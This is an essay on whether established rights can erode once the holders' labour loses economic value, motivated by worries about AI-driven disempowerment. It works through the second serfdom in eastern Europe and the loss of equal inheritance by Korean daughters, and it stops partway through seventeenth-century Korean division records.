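# Can established human rights erode once their economic foundations disappear?

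## What it means for a right to rest on an economic foundation

A right has an economic foundation when the people who hold power gain something material by respecting it. A landlord who needs tenants has a reason to honour their leases. A government that relies on conscripts and income tax to fight its wars has a reason to keep soldiers and taxpayers willing. Most rights have other supports too, such as courts, voters and a common belief that the right is just, and it is hard to tell how much each one matters while all of them are in place. History offers a partial test, because economic conditions have sometimes changed after people had gained a right. Peasants in eastern Europe lost the freedom to move, daughters in Korea lost equal inheritance, and France re-enslaved freed people in its colonies. In other places, people whose labour had little value kept their rights or gained new ones.

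The question arises now because of artificial intelligence. If AI systems come to do most of the valuable work, the argument runs, governments could live on taxes from AI profits, firms could produce without employees and armies could fight with few soldiers, so neither states nor owners would need most people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe people losing influence step by step in this way, and the *intelligence curse* hypothesis is that states and companies would then have no incentive to care about ordinary people. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the outcome as a tail risk, an improbable but very harmful one, in which elites would have an incentive to unwind twentieth-century reforms such as public education. The legal scholar Stephen Holmes (2026), in *The AI curse*, thinks the danger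 begins well before ordinary people become useless, as soon as AI makes elites less dependent on them.

### Rights in law and rights in practice

A right exists in law when a statute, a constitution or a court recognises it, even if people cannot use it. It exists in practice when people can exercise it and have it enforced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* gives the example of the Thirteenth Amendment, which makes freedom from slavery a right in law in the United States. Whether a farmhand could leave a plantation in the decades after 1865 is a question about the right in practice.

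Rights in law can differ widely from rights in practice. Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg's book *How constitutional rights matter*, which combines global statistics with survey experiments and case studies of five countries, argues that writing a right into a constitution does not automatically make a government respect it. *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* argues that a long list of constitutional rights can give a government excuses to ignore the ones it dislikes, so adding rights in law may erode rights in practice. A right can therefore disappear in practice without being repealed, and a repeal may come long after the right stopped providing much protection.

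How established a right was depends on how long people had held it, how many held it, and what happened when someone violated it. There is no sharp cutoff, but a workable minimum is that a whole class of people held the right, rather than a few favourites, that they had held it long enough to plan their lives around it, and that a court, an official or a settled custom upheld it at least some of the time. A right that lasted centuries before it eroded is better evidence about durability than one that lasted a few years, but the short-lived right still belongs in the comparison if its holders were living by it.

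Most of the rights that people lost in past centuries were not human rights in the modern sense. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the treaties that followed it assign rights to everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have these rights whether or not their country's law or customs include them. People held older freedoms only as members of a group, such as townsmen, free tenants or daughters of landed families. A ruler could take such a freedom away from people by moving them out of the group, without denying that the freedom existed.

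This difference matters less in practice, because universality is a claim about who ought to have a right and does not supply judges or police. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if human rights existed only through enactment, they would depend on political developments, which is why many philosophers look for deeper grounds. For practical purposes, though, it considers enactment far more secure than a grounding in religious belief. So a universal right still depends on legislatures and treasuries, much as a peasant's privilege did. Many modern rights also still depend on status. The right to vote, for example, belongs to adult citizens or residents, and only in their own country.

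The older cases could mislead in either direction. They may make modern rights look more fragile than they are, because the people who lost their freedoms had no human rights treaties to appeal to. But they may also understate the risk in an economy that AI runs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the regimes that revoked rights and seized property still relied on people, which limited how badly those regimes could fail them. Those limits might not hold if AI runs the economy.

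### How labour loses its value

Suppose a landowner's field yields 10 sacks of grain a season with one worker, 16 with two and 20 with three. The third worker's marginal product, the extra output from adding that worker, is 4 sacks, so the owner would not pay the third worker more than that. The worker's outside option, the best alternative to this employer, is a job in a nearby town that pays the equivalent of 3 sacks. The wage will settle between 3 and 4 sacks.

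Now suppose the landowners persuade the king to forbid workers to leave. A third worker still adds 4 sacks, but because he can no longer go to the town, the owner can push his pay down to the 2 sacks he needs to survive. Suppose instead that the town stays open and someone invents a machine that does a worker's job, in the field and in the town, for 1 sack. No employer will now pay a person more than 1 sack, and a person cannot live on that. The worker loses in both cases, but the owner wants him enough to hold him by force only in the first, and would be content to see him go in the second.

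*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an AI version of the machine story. If developers can add AI workers faster than anyone can build factories and infrastructure, capable labour becomes abundant while physical resources stay limited. Each additional worker then contributes less, and human wages could fall below subsistence.

Labour can therefore be scarce, plentiful but still needed, or unneeded. It is scarce when there is a lot of land or other work for each worker. In farming societies, economists call this a high land-labour ratio. Employers then compete for workers, and wages and freedoms may rise unless employers can use labour coercion, which means making people work by force or legal compulsion. The economist Evsey Domar based his model of serfdom on the incentive to use such coercion. Labour is plentiful but still needed when an employer can easily replace any one worker but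 could not do without all of them. A single worker then has little bargaining power, but a strike can still hurt the employer. Labour is unneeded when the owner would do as well or better without any workers.

When historians say that labour lost value, they often mean that it went from scarce to plentiful, as when a population grows. The worry about AI is that labour may no longer be needed, and examples of that are harder to find in the past. The nearest are local, such as tenants on land that a landlord wanted for sheep, or cotton pickers after the mechanical harvester arrived, and they could sometimes find work elsewhere.

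Besides employing people, a state may need them as taxpayers or soldiers, and a firm may need them as customers. Kulveit and colleagues report that the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. By these measures, the economic foundation of modern rights is still largely in place.

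### Three explanations of why rights last

One explanation is that rights last because the powerful depend on the people who hold them. Charles Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) portrayed European rulers as coercive, self-seeking entrepreneurs who had much in common with racketeers. Drawing on Tilly's later work, Kulveit and colleagues argue that even such rulers relied on their populations for labour, taxes and military service, and that this reliance pushed states towards more inclusive and responsive institutions. They also cite the political scientist Margaret Levi, who argued that even tax collection depends on widespread voluntary compliance. Holmes adds that industrial cities paid for sewers because the rich could catch the diseases of the poor, and that Henry Ford paid five dollars a day because mass production required mass consumption.

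Other scholars emphasize leverage, the pressure that the holders of a right can exert through votes, strikes or revolt. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why nineteenth-century elites gave up political power when they could have bought off the poor with money. They argue that once unrest dies down, an elite that still holds all the power has no reason to keep paying. The poor can foresee this, so a promise of future payments does not calm them. Extending the franchise, the right to vote, changes who will decide on those payments. It therefore works as a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise believable now by making it harder to break later.

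*Workers of the World, Unite!* tested this theory on two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938. It measured the threat of revolution in each country by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, because the country's own voting reforms are less likely to have caused those events, and found strong support for the theory. It also found some evidence that war triggered suffrage reform, as one would expect if rulers needed soldiers. But these results concern why elites granted the vote, and a right may survive for other reasons.

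In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg examined six political rights on the hypothesis that a constitutional right improves practice when it creates organisations with the means and motive to defend it. In *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, a review of their later book, the legal scholar Katerina Linos explains that they contrast freedom of religion, the right to unionise and the right to form parties, which come with churches, unions and parties, with freedom from torture, which has no such constituency. These organisations can keep their members together because they offer benefits mainly to them. Linos looked for the same pattern early in the COVID-19 pandemic and thought that religious and union rights were faring somewhat better than free movement and education, but warned that it was too soon to know which restrictions would last.

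The remaining explanation is that people may respect a right because they think it is just, and courts and officials may keep applying it out of conviction or routine, regardless of who benefits. Linos cites Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink for a version of this in which rights work like a ratchet. One generation of leaders repeats the language of human rights because international society expects it, and the next grows up hearing that language everywhere and comes to believe it.

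Welfare states could be evidence that rights rest on belief, but they fit explanations based on leverage or need about as well. The editor's introduction to Matt Bruenig's *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026) points out that most Americans have no job at any given time, because they are children, elderly or full-time carers, among other reasons, and that benefits, free education and guaranteed health care already support people who do not work. But pensioners can vote, which gives them leverage, and the economy will need today's children as workers.

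### What each explanation predicts

If people have rights only because they are needed, those whose labour is no longer needed would be expected to lose their rights, whatever the constitution promises. The loss would probably appear in practice before it appeared in law, since a right is easier to neglect than to repeal. People who could never work, and whom the state does not need in any other way, would be expected to have had few rights all along. The prediction is less clear when labour is scarce, because employers who need workers have a reason to offer them good terms but also a reason to stop them from leaving. A fall in the value of labour might even free people, because holding them would no longer be profitable.

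The leverage explanation makes everything depend on whether people keep some means of imposing costs after their labour has lost its value. Holmes is pessimistic about this: "Where there is no need, there is no leverage." That seems right for strikes and for refusing to pay tax. It is less clearly right for votes, which count the same whether or not the voter has a job, or for mass protest. Linos mentions research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan according to which governments have particular reason to worry once 3.5% of the population turns out, and a crowd of that size could consist entirely of the unemployed. (It does help the crowd if the soldiers facing it are people who might refuse to shoot.)

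An example from Holmes also shows that leverage need not come from work. Data centres need land, water, electricity and local permission, and in a Gallup survey of March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building one in their own area. A determined government could override local opposition, for instance by compulsory purchase. The leverage explanation therefore predicts that well-organised rights holders will keep their rights even after their labour loses its value, and that anyone who wants to remove a right will first attack the vote, the union or the party that defends it.

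If belief sustains rights, they should outlast a fall in the value of labour, at least while the people who learned the belief remain in charge. If a right is lost, a change of doctrine or ruling group should come first, and the timing should be only weakly related to the state of the labour market. A slower variant, in which beliefs drift over a generation or two once they stop being convenient, is harder to rule out. Rights would then still depend on the need for labour, but with a long delay.

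### Questions for each case

Need, leverage and belief often weaken together, so a simple comparison of before and after will rarely separate them. The order of events is more informative, as is the question of who wanted the change. Seven questions bring these out:

1. Which right was it, and did people hold it in law, in practice or both?
2. What supported it? Someone may have needed the holders, or feared them, or the right may have rested on custom and conviction.
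3. What changed? In particular, did labour become scarcer, more plentiful or unneeded, or did its value stay where it was?
4. Who gained from the loss? If nobody with power stood to profit, a purely economic account is in trouble.
5. How did they remove the right: by statute, by court ruling, by violence, or by ceasing to enforce it?
6. What resisted, and did the resistance delay the loss or limit it?
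7. Did the right return? If it came back while the holders' labour was still worth little, then need cannot be the whole explanation.

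## The second serfdom: how peasants in eastern Europe lost the freedom to move

The second serfdom was the spread and tightening of serfdom in central and eastern Europe from about the fifteenth century, while it was dying out in the west. A serf was a peasant who was legally tied to a lord's estate and owed the lord unpaid labour. Serfs usually had a farm, a family and some belongings, but they could not leave without permission, and the lord was often their judge. Many had ancestors who had been free to leave and, in some places, had owned their land. The change affected most people in the countryside. In eighteenth-century Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, serfs made up over 99% of the rural population (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, *Was Domar Right?*, 2021).

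### From contract to bondage

The sequence is easiest to follow in Estonia, because it began with contracts. Crusaders from Denmark and the German lands conquered the country between 1208 and 1227, but the Estonians surrendered on agreed terms. According to *Contagious coercion* (Raster, 2023), they kept the right to move freely, owned their land and could leave it to their children. In return, each household worked about two days a week for its lord and paid a tithe and taxes, mostly in grain.

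During the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries the lords, whom historians call Baltic Germans, took these rights away. Estonians could no longer own land or leave it, and their labour dues rose. The lord set the dues and was also the judge in the local court where a peasant could have complained about them. The historian Toivo Raun, whom Raster quotes, dates the start of Estonian serfdom to the second half of the fourteenth century and its "juridical confirmation" to the seventeenth. Most peasants had therefore lost the right to leave in practice long before legislation fully removed it.

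In Poland, too, practice differed from the law. Domar notes in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) that under the constitution of 1493 a peasant could still leave once he had settled accounts with his landlord. Yet in 1444 the gentry of Galicia had asked the government to stop other landlords from interfering with peasants' moves, so some landlords must have been doing so. The Statute of Piotrków of 1496 then allowed only one peasant a year to leave each village. Further acts against free movement followed in 1510, 1519, 1520 and 1532. The 1520 legislation also required at least one day's labour a week for a full-sized holding, and by the end of the sixteenth century Polish peasants were serfs.

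Bohemian lords were extracting forced labour by 1350, and they demanded more after the nobility's victory in the Hussite Wars, the religious and civil wars of the 1420s and 1430s. Between 1450 and 1500 the crown and parliament passed laws entitling landlords to still more labour and letting them restrict migration. A serf then needed his lord's consent even to move to another village on the same estate. If he ran away to another estate, the law required its owner to punish him and send him back.

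In Russia a peasant could at first leave once a year, around Yuri's Day in late autumn. According to the encyclopedia article *Serfdom in Russia*, the state abolished this right and gave lords five years to search for a runaway. A decree of 1607 imposed fines for hiding runaways. The law code of 1649 tied peasants to estates permanently and removed the time limit for recovering runaways, and in 1658 flight became a crime. The historian Stanziani cautions that these dates don't show a steady loss of freedom. Until the first half of the seventeenth century, he writes, people assumed the restrictions were temporary, and many peasants still moved about freely. If he is right, some Russians kept the right in practice for decades after they had lost it in law, the reverse of what happened in Estonia.

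### What a lord gained by binding his workers

Domar took his idea from the Russian historian Vasily Kliuchevsky. From the later fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars against Poland-Lithuania, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars, and it could not pay for its armies out of taxes alone. It therefore gave land to military servitors, who were supposed to live and equip themselves from the work of the peasants on it. After Moscow began to conquer the Volga region in 1552, however, many peasants left the centre of the country for better soil, and landowners competed fiercely for those who remained.

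The logic is easy to see with numbers. Suppose a worker produces 100 a year and needs 40 to live. Where good land is plentiful, one more worker adds as much as the last one did, so his marginal product is also 100. A lord who pays 60 will lose him to a neighbour who pays 70, and the neighbour will lose him to someone who pays 80, until the wage is close to 100. The lord then owns land that earns him almost nothing. If the worker may not leave, the lord can keep him on 40 and take up to 60 for himself. (In practice he takes less than that, because he has to pay overseers, chase runaways and put up with people who work as little as they can.)

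If the population grows until land is scarce, the average worker may still produce 70, but one more worker on the same fields adds only 45. With many people looking for work, the wage falls to about 45, and the lord collects around 25 per worker as rent without forcing anyone to stay. When workers are this numerous, Domar writes, "they become free provided they stay poor." Binding them would bring the lord at most 5 more per worker, which might not pay for the overseers.

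Evsey Domar argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, although any two of them can. The American North had free land and free farmers, but no large class of landowners living off other people's work. Russia after 1649 had plenty of land and a landowning class, but its peasants were not free.

The argument depends on the government siding with the landowners. A single lord cannot abolish his peasants' freedom to move, because every other lord gains by taking them in. Klein and colleagues compare the lords to a cartel, whose members profit from an agreement but profit even more from cheating on it. Rulers solved this problem by requiring lords by law to return one another's runaway serfs.

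Russian lords disagreed about such a law. The great magnates could attract peasants with privileges and protection, so they favoured free movement, while the servitors, who lost peasants to them, wanted it stopped. Domar thinks it mattered that Ivan the Terrible and then the upheavals of 1598 to 1613 weakened the magnates. The treasury also disliked migration because it disrupted tax collection. Even peasant communities objected when members left, because the remaining households had to pay the missing members' share of the tax.

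Domar did not explain why a government takes one side or the other, which he admitted weakened his model. Abundant land on its own leads to family farms, and it leads to serfdom only if a ruler with an army wants a landowning class and is prepared to tie peasants to the land to support it. He still expected abundant land and serfdom to occur together more often than not.

### Why the same plague freed peasants in the west

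The Black Death of the mid-fourteenth century killed so many people in western Europe that land became plentiful. By Domar's hypothesis, this should have made lords keener to bind the surviving peasants, but serfdom there declined. Domar conceded that his hypothesis was "of little value" in explaining this. He guessed that English landowners were divided, because those who had lost most of their peasants hoped to attract peasants from other estates, while those who had lost few wanted to stop theirs from leaving.

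Other historians had drawn the opposite lesson from the plague. Michael Postan argued that labour shortage freed English serfs, because vacant farms and town workshops gave them somewhere to go. In *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976), Robert Brenner rejected both kinds of explanation because the number of workers had fallen across the continent, yet serfdom had then declined in some societies and intensified in others. He thought the outcome depended on the struggle between lords and peasants. He also complained, in a passage reprinted in *The Brenner Debate* (1985), that class structure tends to "creep back in" when historians apply a population model to real events that the model cannot explain.

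Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, showed how labor scarcity could either increase or reduce coercion. In their model, an employer spends money on "guns", meaning armed guards, friendly courts and anything else that helps him punish a worker for turning down the job. A worker who refuses gets what he could have elsewhere minus the punishment, so he will accept worse terms. The more the worker's output is worth, the more effort the employer wants from him, and the more the employer saves by using force in place of rewards. Better options elsewhere have the opposite effect, because the employer has to pay more to motivate the worker and so settles for less effort and uses less force.

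Labour scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages coercion, but it also raises what they could earn elsewhere, which discourages it. The result depends on which rises more. Suppose that before a plague a worker's output sells for 60 and he could earn 45 in a town, a gap of 15. After the plague, his output in the west might sell for 75 and the town wage might rise to 70. The gap shrinks to 5, and coercion becomes less profitable. In the east, his output might sell for 90 because foreign buyers want grain, while the few small towns offer only 50. The gap there grows to 40, and coercion becomes more profitable.

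This is Acemoglu and Wolitzky's answer to Brenner. They offer it as a plausible reading, without measurements of prices and town wages. It is also compatible with Brenner's point about power, because lords and rulers helped determine a peasant's outside option. Bohemian royal towns, where serfdom did not apply, declined in number and political power after 1547. In Estonia, the Baltic Germans controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways.

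In the model, plentiful labour can also encourage coercion. If an employer must pay for guards before knowing how many workers he will find, the guards are a better investment where workers are numerous. Acemoglu and Wolitzky connect this with earlier research by Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who found that European colonisers were more likely to set up coercive institutions in densely populated places.

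### Grain for western Europe

Demand for grain may have mattered more than the shortage of people. The historian Marian Małowist argued that large exports to western Europe tightened serfdom in the east, where lords grew the grain on their own estates. If so, eastern labour became valuable because the grain it produced sold well, whether or not workers were scarce.

The dates only partly support this explanation. Grain was already an important Estonian export while peasants could still move, so exports and free movement were compatible for a time. In Bohemia, the laws of 1450 to 1500 came before many landlords expanded their own farms and set up breweries, mines and textile works, which happened after 1550. Selling the output of these businesses gave landlords a reason to demand more labour, but it can hardly explain laws that already existed. Trade may therefore explain the later increases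 in labour dues better than it explains the original loss of free movement.

The two causes are difficult to separate further, since plague and exports both raised what a lord could earn from a worker. Under either explanation, peasants lost their freedom when their work was worth a lot to lords.

### Bohemian villages in 1757

Comparisons between countries cannot easily separate the effects of land supply from those of politics. Klein and colleagues therefore compared villages within Bohemia, where the same national laws applied to everyone. They used a 1757 tax register that recorded the land, households and labour dues of 11,336 villages, more than 95% of the total. The average village had about 13 households and owed its lord 27 days of human labour a week, or roughly two days per household. Many households also had to send draft animals.

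The dues are unlikely to have affected the amount of land per household, for instance by driving people away, because under the rules of serfdom serfs could not simply leave and a village's founding charter fixed the number and size of its farms. Something unrecorded, such as the kind of work a lord needed, might also have influenced both the dues and land per household. To address this, the researchers used a register from 1654, which they could match to 5,199 of the villages. They used each village's land per household in 1654, counting farms left empty by the Thirty Years War, to predict its land per household in 1757, then tested whether the predicted part was related to the dues.

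Villages with more land per household owed more forced labour. Where land was scarcest, 10% more land per household raised the days of human labour by nearly 4%. The effect weakened as land became more plentiful and disappeared at about 17 hectares per household, around twice the average. It was much stronger when the work of animals was included. Then, 10% more land meant at least 5% more forced labour in nearly 95% of the villages. The researchers' explanation is that a lord can easily see whether a team of oxen has turned up, but can less easily tell whether a man is working properly.

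Klein and colleagues call the overall effect "not huge", though not trivial either, which seems fair. The effect is on how hard lords used a power they already had. All the villages were under serfdom, so comparing them cannot explain why the crown and parliament created that power. The method also assumes that no unmeasured influence from before 1654 still affected the dues a century later, which is hard to check.

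The results for towns give little support to the idea that towns freed serfs. In this study, a village's access to most kinds of town had hardly any relationship to its labour dues, and villages with better access to the larger towns outside their own estate owed more labour. These towns may have helped landlords, who sold their produce there, while the townspeople used their privileges to keep serfs out of competing trades. But Bohemian towns were few and small. Only 3 to 4% of the population lived in towns of over 5,000 people, compared with 17 to 19% in western Europe, so we can infer little from this result about what strong, independent towns could have done.

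The register also contains evidence that old promises could still protect people. About 16% of the villages owed no forced labour in 1757, thanks to privileges that lords had granted generations or centuries earlier. A village could resist a new obligation much more effectively than an increase in an existing one, and a lord who tried to impose a new one might face lawsuits, appeals and revolts. The protection was limited, since these villagers still needed permission to move. But their lords presumably wanted free labour from them too, and custom and law prevented it.

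### Estonian manors after three plagues

Raster's study comes closer to an experiment, because plague reduced the number of workers suddenly and unevenly. Under Swedish rule, officials drew up registers of each peasant household, its land and the labour it owed. The registers were binding on both sides, and the practice continued after Russia conquered the country in 1710. Raster transcribed thousands of entries and compared manors after the plagues of 1605–6, 1657 and 1710–12.

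The last of these plagues killed an estimated 57% of the population. Losses ranged from nobody on some manors to every serf on others, and the differences between neighbouring manors puzzled even contemporaries. Raster tested whether earlier dues, soil, climate, distance to roads or local revolts predicted the deaths, and within a county none did. He also found that before the plague, the area of farmed land had followed similar trends on badly hit and lightly hit manors, so it is reasonable to treat the local pattern of deaths as close to random.

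He measures coercion by the number of days of labour a week that a lord demanded for each Haken of land, a unit of about six hectares. The average was about 7 days in the 1638 registers and about 27 in those of 1732, though the two samples do not cover the same manors, so this is only a rough guide to the trend. By 1732, a household with a quarter of a Haken would have owed about seven days a week and had to send somebody to the lord's fields every day.

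After the plague of 1710–12, manors that had lost more people demanded more labour from the survivors. A loss one standard deviation larger, roughly the difference between a typical manor and a badly hit one, was associated with about 2.2 extra days per Haken, or 8% of the average. When Raster used recorded plague deaths to predict the population loss, the estimate rose to about 5.3 days, or 20%. Peasants paid their rent in labour, so rents rose where many people had died, whereas in a free market they would have fallen because each survivor had more land to choose from.

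The larger estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from a fraction of a day to about ten days. The effects of the two earlier plagues are much smaller, at 2 to 3% of average dues, and the evidence for them is weaker. Raster had no death counts for those plagues and used population changes instead, which also reflect births and migration, and the registers date from about thirty years after each outbreak. Still, all three effects are in the same direction. Raster also reports that scarcity raised coercion more where peasants had fewer alternatives and lords faced less competition for workers.

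Export prices can hardly explain these results, since he compared manors in the same parish that sold into the same markets. Export prices could explain part of the nationwide rise in dues, but comparing neighbouring manors cannot detect that effect.

### Why being needed did not protect them

Eastern European peasants lost their freedom to move even though landlords still needed their labour, so being needed was not enough to protect their rights. Małowist argued that in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, the region's thin population led landlords to make concessions to peasants and relax their labour dues. Later, once landlords could stop peasants from leaving, with help from the state and from one another, the scarcity of labour gave them a reason to take away the peasants' freedom.

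The state needed the peasants too. In Bohemia, serfs supplied most of the taxes and most of the army's conscripts, so the Habsburg rulers had an interest in stopping landlords from ruining them. But the state relied on the landlords to collect those taxes and choose those conscripts. Serfs revolted repeatedly between 1680 and 1775, and each time the state sent soldiers to help the landlords and offered the serfs relief that made little difference. In Russia, the state's military needs helped cause serfdom, because the soldiers it needed most lived off the peasants. A ruler's need for people therefore gives them little protection if he can reach them only through a class that profits from their bondage.

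The Swedish crown's disapproval of serfdom did not achieve much in Estonia either. Sweden had no serfdom at home, and the crown was appalled by the condition of the Estonians after it took over the country. But it confirmed the privileges of the Baltic German nobility, who successfully resisted its later attempts to abolish serfdom. The Estonians had rebelled without success in 1558, on the grounds that their lords had failed to protect them from a Russian invasion.

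Peasants did get some benefits from being needed by landlords. After the Thirty Years War emptied many Bohemian farms, landlords offered building timber and temporary reductions in rent and labour obligations to people who would take the farms on. They had to keep their workers alive and the farms occupied to have any labour to take. Once the farms were full again, the landlords withdrew the concessions.

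The second serfdom is poor evidence about what happens when labour becomes worthless. These peasants lost their freedom because their work was valuable. The same was true of the freed people in the French colonies whom Napoleon's government returned to slavery in 1802. In Domar's model, a lord gains from binding a worker only as long as the worker adds more to output than he needs to live on. An economy in which AI did nearly all the work would remove the motive for binding workers, but also the motive for offering them timber and rent reductions.

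### Freedom without land

In the same model, a lord might free his serfs voluntarily when workers are plentiful. Suppose a serf produces a fifth less than a free worker. Where land is plentiful, a free worker produces 100 and costs 100 in wages, while a serf produces 80 and costs 40, so the lord keeps his serfs. Where workers are plentiful, a free worker produces 45 and costs 45, while a serf produces 36 and still costs 40, so the lord does better without him. Domar expected this to happen in societies where the population kept growing and technology stood still. He did not think technical progress would necessarily have the same effect, because it can raise free workers' wages as fast as it raises their productivity advantage over serfs.

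Estonia fits this pattern fairly well. Its population had recovered to its pre-plague level by about 1772. In 1816 the nobles' own assembly abolished serfdom in the province of Estonia, and abolition followed in Courland in 1817 and in Livonia, which included the south of present-day Estonia, in 1819. But there were other pressures too. Young scholars from the German lands had brought Enlightenment ideas, and serfs had revolted. *The Emancipation Debate in Livland, 1817-1819* describes landlords who spent their energy supervising an unwilling workforce and mostly could not afford better equipment. Some of them may have believed in emancipation, but Raster doubts that altruism explains much, given what came next.

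The new laws freed the peasants but left the land to the nobility. Zemitis's *Abolition of Serfdom in the Baltics* describes their condition with the German word *vogelfrei*, which literally means "free as a bird" but can also mean "outlawed". Many lords evicted peasants from their farms, as landlords in the Scottish Highlands were doing to unwanted tenants at the time. Luts-Sootak and Siimets-Gross's *Baltic Peasants After Emancipation* adds that the former serfs did not become free and equal persons as the French did after their revolution. The peasants had regained the right to move, but not the land their ancestors had owned and bequeathed.

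Peasants who stayed on their farms also continued to owe labour for them until the authorities outlawed the practice in Livonia in 1849 and in Estonia in 1856. Moving was now legal, but migrants had to register with the police, and those records show that people did move. Raster found that migrants went, on average, to manors that demanded 2.28 fewer days of labour a week per Haken than the ones they had left.

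Historians generally say that living standards fell in the decades after abolition, but Lust (2013), in *The Impact of the Baltic Emancipation Reforms on Peasant-Landlord Relations*, warned that researchers still needed to check this against the archives. There is less doubt that the terms were bad. The Baltic laws set no deadline for selling farms to the peasants and no limit on the price, and the state offered buyers no credit. Lust, in *Prospering despite the adverse terms of emancipation?*, calls these terms the least favourable to peasants of all the emancipation schemes. Even so, the wealth of peasant farmers in northern Livonia grew as much as tenfold between 1850 and 1913. That figure is not adjusted for price changes, and it covers only peasants who had farms, not those who were evicted.

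## How daughters in Korea lost equal inheritance

Daughters of landed families in Korea lost their land to their own brothers, whereas Estonian peasants lost theirs to lords who had conquered them. For centuries, Korean sons and daughters had taken equal shares of their parents' land and slaves, and in the late fifteenth century the government wrote the custom into its law code. By the eighteenth century, daughters in these families generally inherited little or nothing, although the rule was still in the code. The legislature did not restore equal shares until 1989.

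### Heirs under the Goryeo dynasty

The Goryeo dynasty ruled Korea from 918 to 1392. In *The Impact of Confucianism on the Korean Kinship System*, the historian Martina Deuchler (2021) describes a Goryeo aristocracy that traced descent through mothers as well as fathers. Brothers and sisters inherited equal shares of their parents' land and slaves, and in some circumstances they also inherited from each other. After a wedding, the husband usually moved in with his wife's parents, and the couple raised their children there. A wife kept her own property, and she could leave her husband because her family would take her and her children back.

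Much of this property consisted of slaves, so a daughter's right to inherit was partly a right to own other people. Koreans held slaves for some 1,500 years, according to Mark Peterson's *Property ownership in traditional Korea*. The history of this inheritance right is also mostly that of the upper class. In *Caught in Confucius' Shadow*, Cho (1998) warns that what historians know about the rules for women under the next dynasty applies with certainty only to royal and upper-class families.

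Deuchler gives an economic reason for equal shares: "People were scarcer than land." A larger household could farm more land, and siblings who expected to share the estate had a reason to stay together. If, for example, each married couple allows a household to farm ten more fields and there is unused land nearby, a family that gives its daughter nothing may lose her, her husband and the ten fields. The family loses little by giving her a share, since it can clear more land. Once there is no land left to clear, another couple adds much less to the harvest, and the daughter's share has to come out of her brothers'.

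In eastern Europe, labour was scarce relative to land, which gave lords a reason to bind peasants to the land. Korean aristocrats faced a similar shortage of people and responded by offering their relatives good terms while using slaves in the fields.

Deuchler offers no figures for land or population, so this is only a plausible explanation of the custom. She also gives a political reason. A large kin group had more influence, and a man proved his aristocratic status by naming four ancestors, one of whom was his mother's father. This reason remained after daughters lost their equal inheritance, since elite families still needed wives of good descent to pass on their status until the next dynasty ended in 1910.

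### A Confucian government that kept equal shares

In 1392 a general, Yi Seong-gye, founded the Joseon dynasty with the help of scholars who wanted to remake Korean society. The scholars followed Neo-Confucianism, a revival of Confucian thought that the Chinese philosopher Zhu Xi had systematised in the twelfth century. In its ideal family, descent ran from father to eldest son, who performed the rites for the family's ancestors. This was very different from Korean families, which treated siblings equally and took in sons-in-law.

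The reformers began by ranking wives. A Goryeo aristocrat could have several wives of equal rank, but only one could be the mother of the ritual heir, the son who would lead the rites. A law of 1413 therefore made husbands name one wife as primary and the rest as secondary. The children of secondary wives lost their full place in the father's family and received less of his property, and the sons among them could not sit the civil service examinations. The law left the shares of a primary wife's daughters unchanged, but it established that the state could rank a man's children as heirs, and families quarrelled over the rankings for decades.

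The government compromised on daughters' inheritance. The State Code, which officials compiled between 1471 and 1485, confirmed that sons and daughters inherited equally. According to *Rites and Rights*, by the legal historian Marie Seong-Hak Kim, the ritual heir received an extra one-fifth of a share. If a couple left 42 slaves to two sons and two daughters, the ritual heir would get 12 and each of the others 10.

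Equal inheritance was a legal right, and for a time heirs could enforce it. According to Cho, a father could not depart from the statutory shares even in his will, and a child who received too little could sue no matter how many years had passed. But Marie Kim considers it debatable how effectively officials implemented the rule.

Korean officials also defended the old marriage custom against the reformers. In 1516 a minister argued that customs differ from place to place and that brides could not be made to move to their husbands' homes. In 1574, nearly two centuries after the dynasty adopted Neo-Confucianism, censors pressed King Seonjo to impose the Chinese practice, one of the central Neo-Confucian family rules. He refused, saying there was no need for a new institution.

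### Division records, from the fifteenth century to 1680

When parents died, or sometimes before, the heirs drew up a document listing who received which slaves and which fields. Some families kept these records, so historians can check whether people followed the code.

Google Arts & Culture describes a record in which the seven children of Son So, an official honoured under a fifteenth-century king, divided 134 slaves, each receiving 18 or 19. Another record on the site shows a less even division. Lady Kim left 58 slaves, and her heirs were a son, An Sun (1504–1578), and a daughter. According to its preface, the division should be equal, except that the son should have more because he will perform the ancestral services. He received 33 slaves, leaving at most 25 for his sister. Under the code's formula he would have received about 32, so the family kept close to the law, at least for the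 slaves.

In 1566 the philosopher Yi I and his brothers and sisters divided the land and slaves of both their parents. They agreed to give one slave to anyone who tracked down a runaway, and then to distribute the rest in order of age, following the State Code.

Daughters remained heirs well into the seventeenth century, as three cases on Google Arts & Culture show. The two sons and daughter of Yi Hoe, eldest son of the admiral Yi Sunsin, all took part in an inheritance division in 1624. In 1661 they made that draft official and added slaves it had left out. A concubine named Yun Joi followed her husband's 1645 will and divided her land equally among two daughters and a granddaughter, giving each about ten *majigi* (a measure based on the seed needed to sow a plot). Her case involved no slaves and, apparently, no competing sons. In 1680 another family's heirs still included the eldest daughter,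 but the first son's share now contained a reserve for ancestral services.

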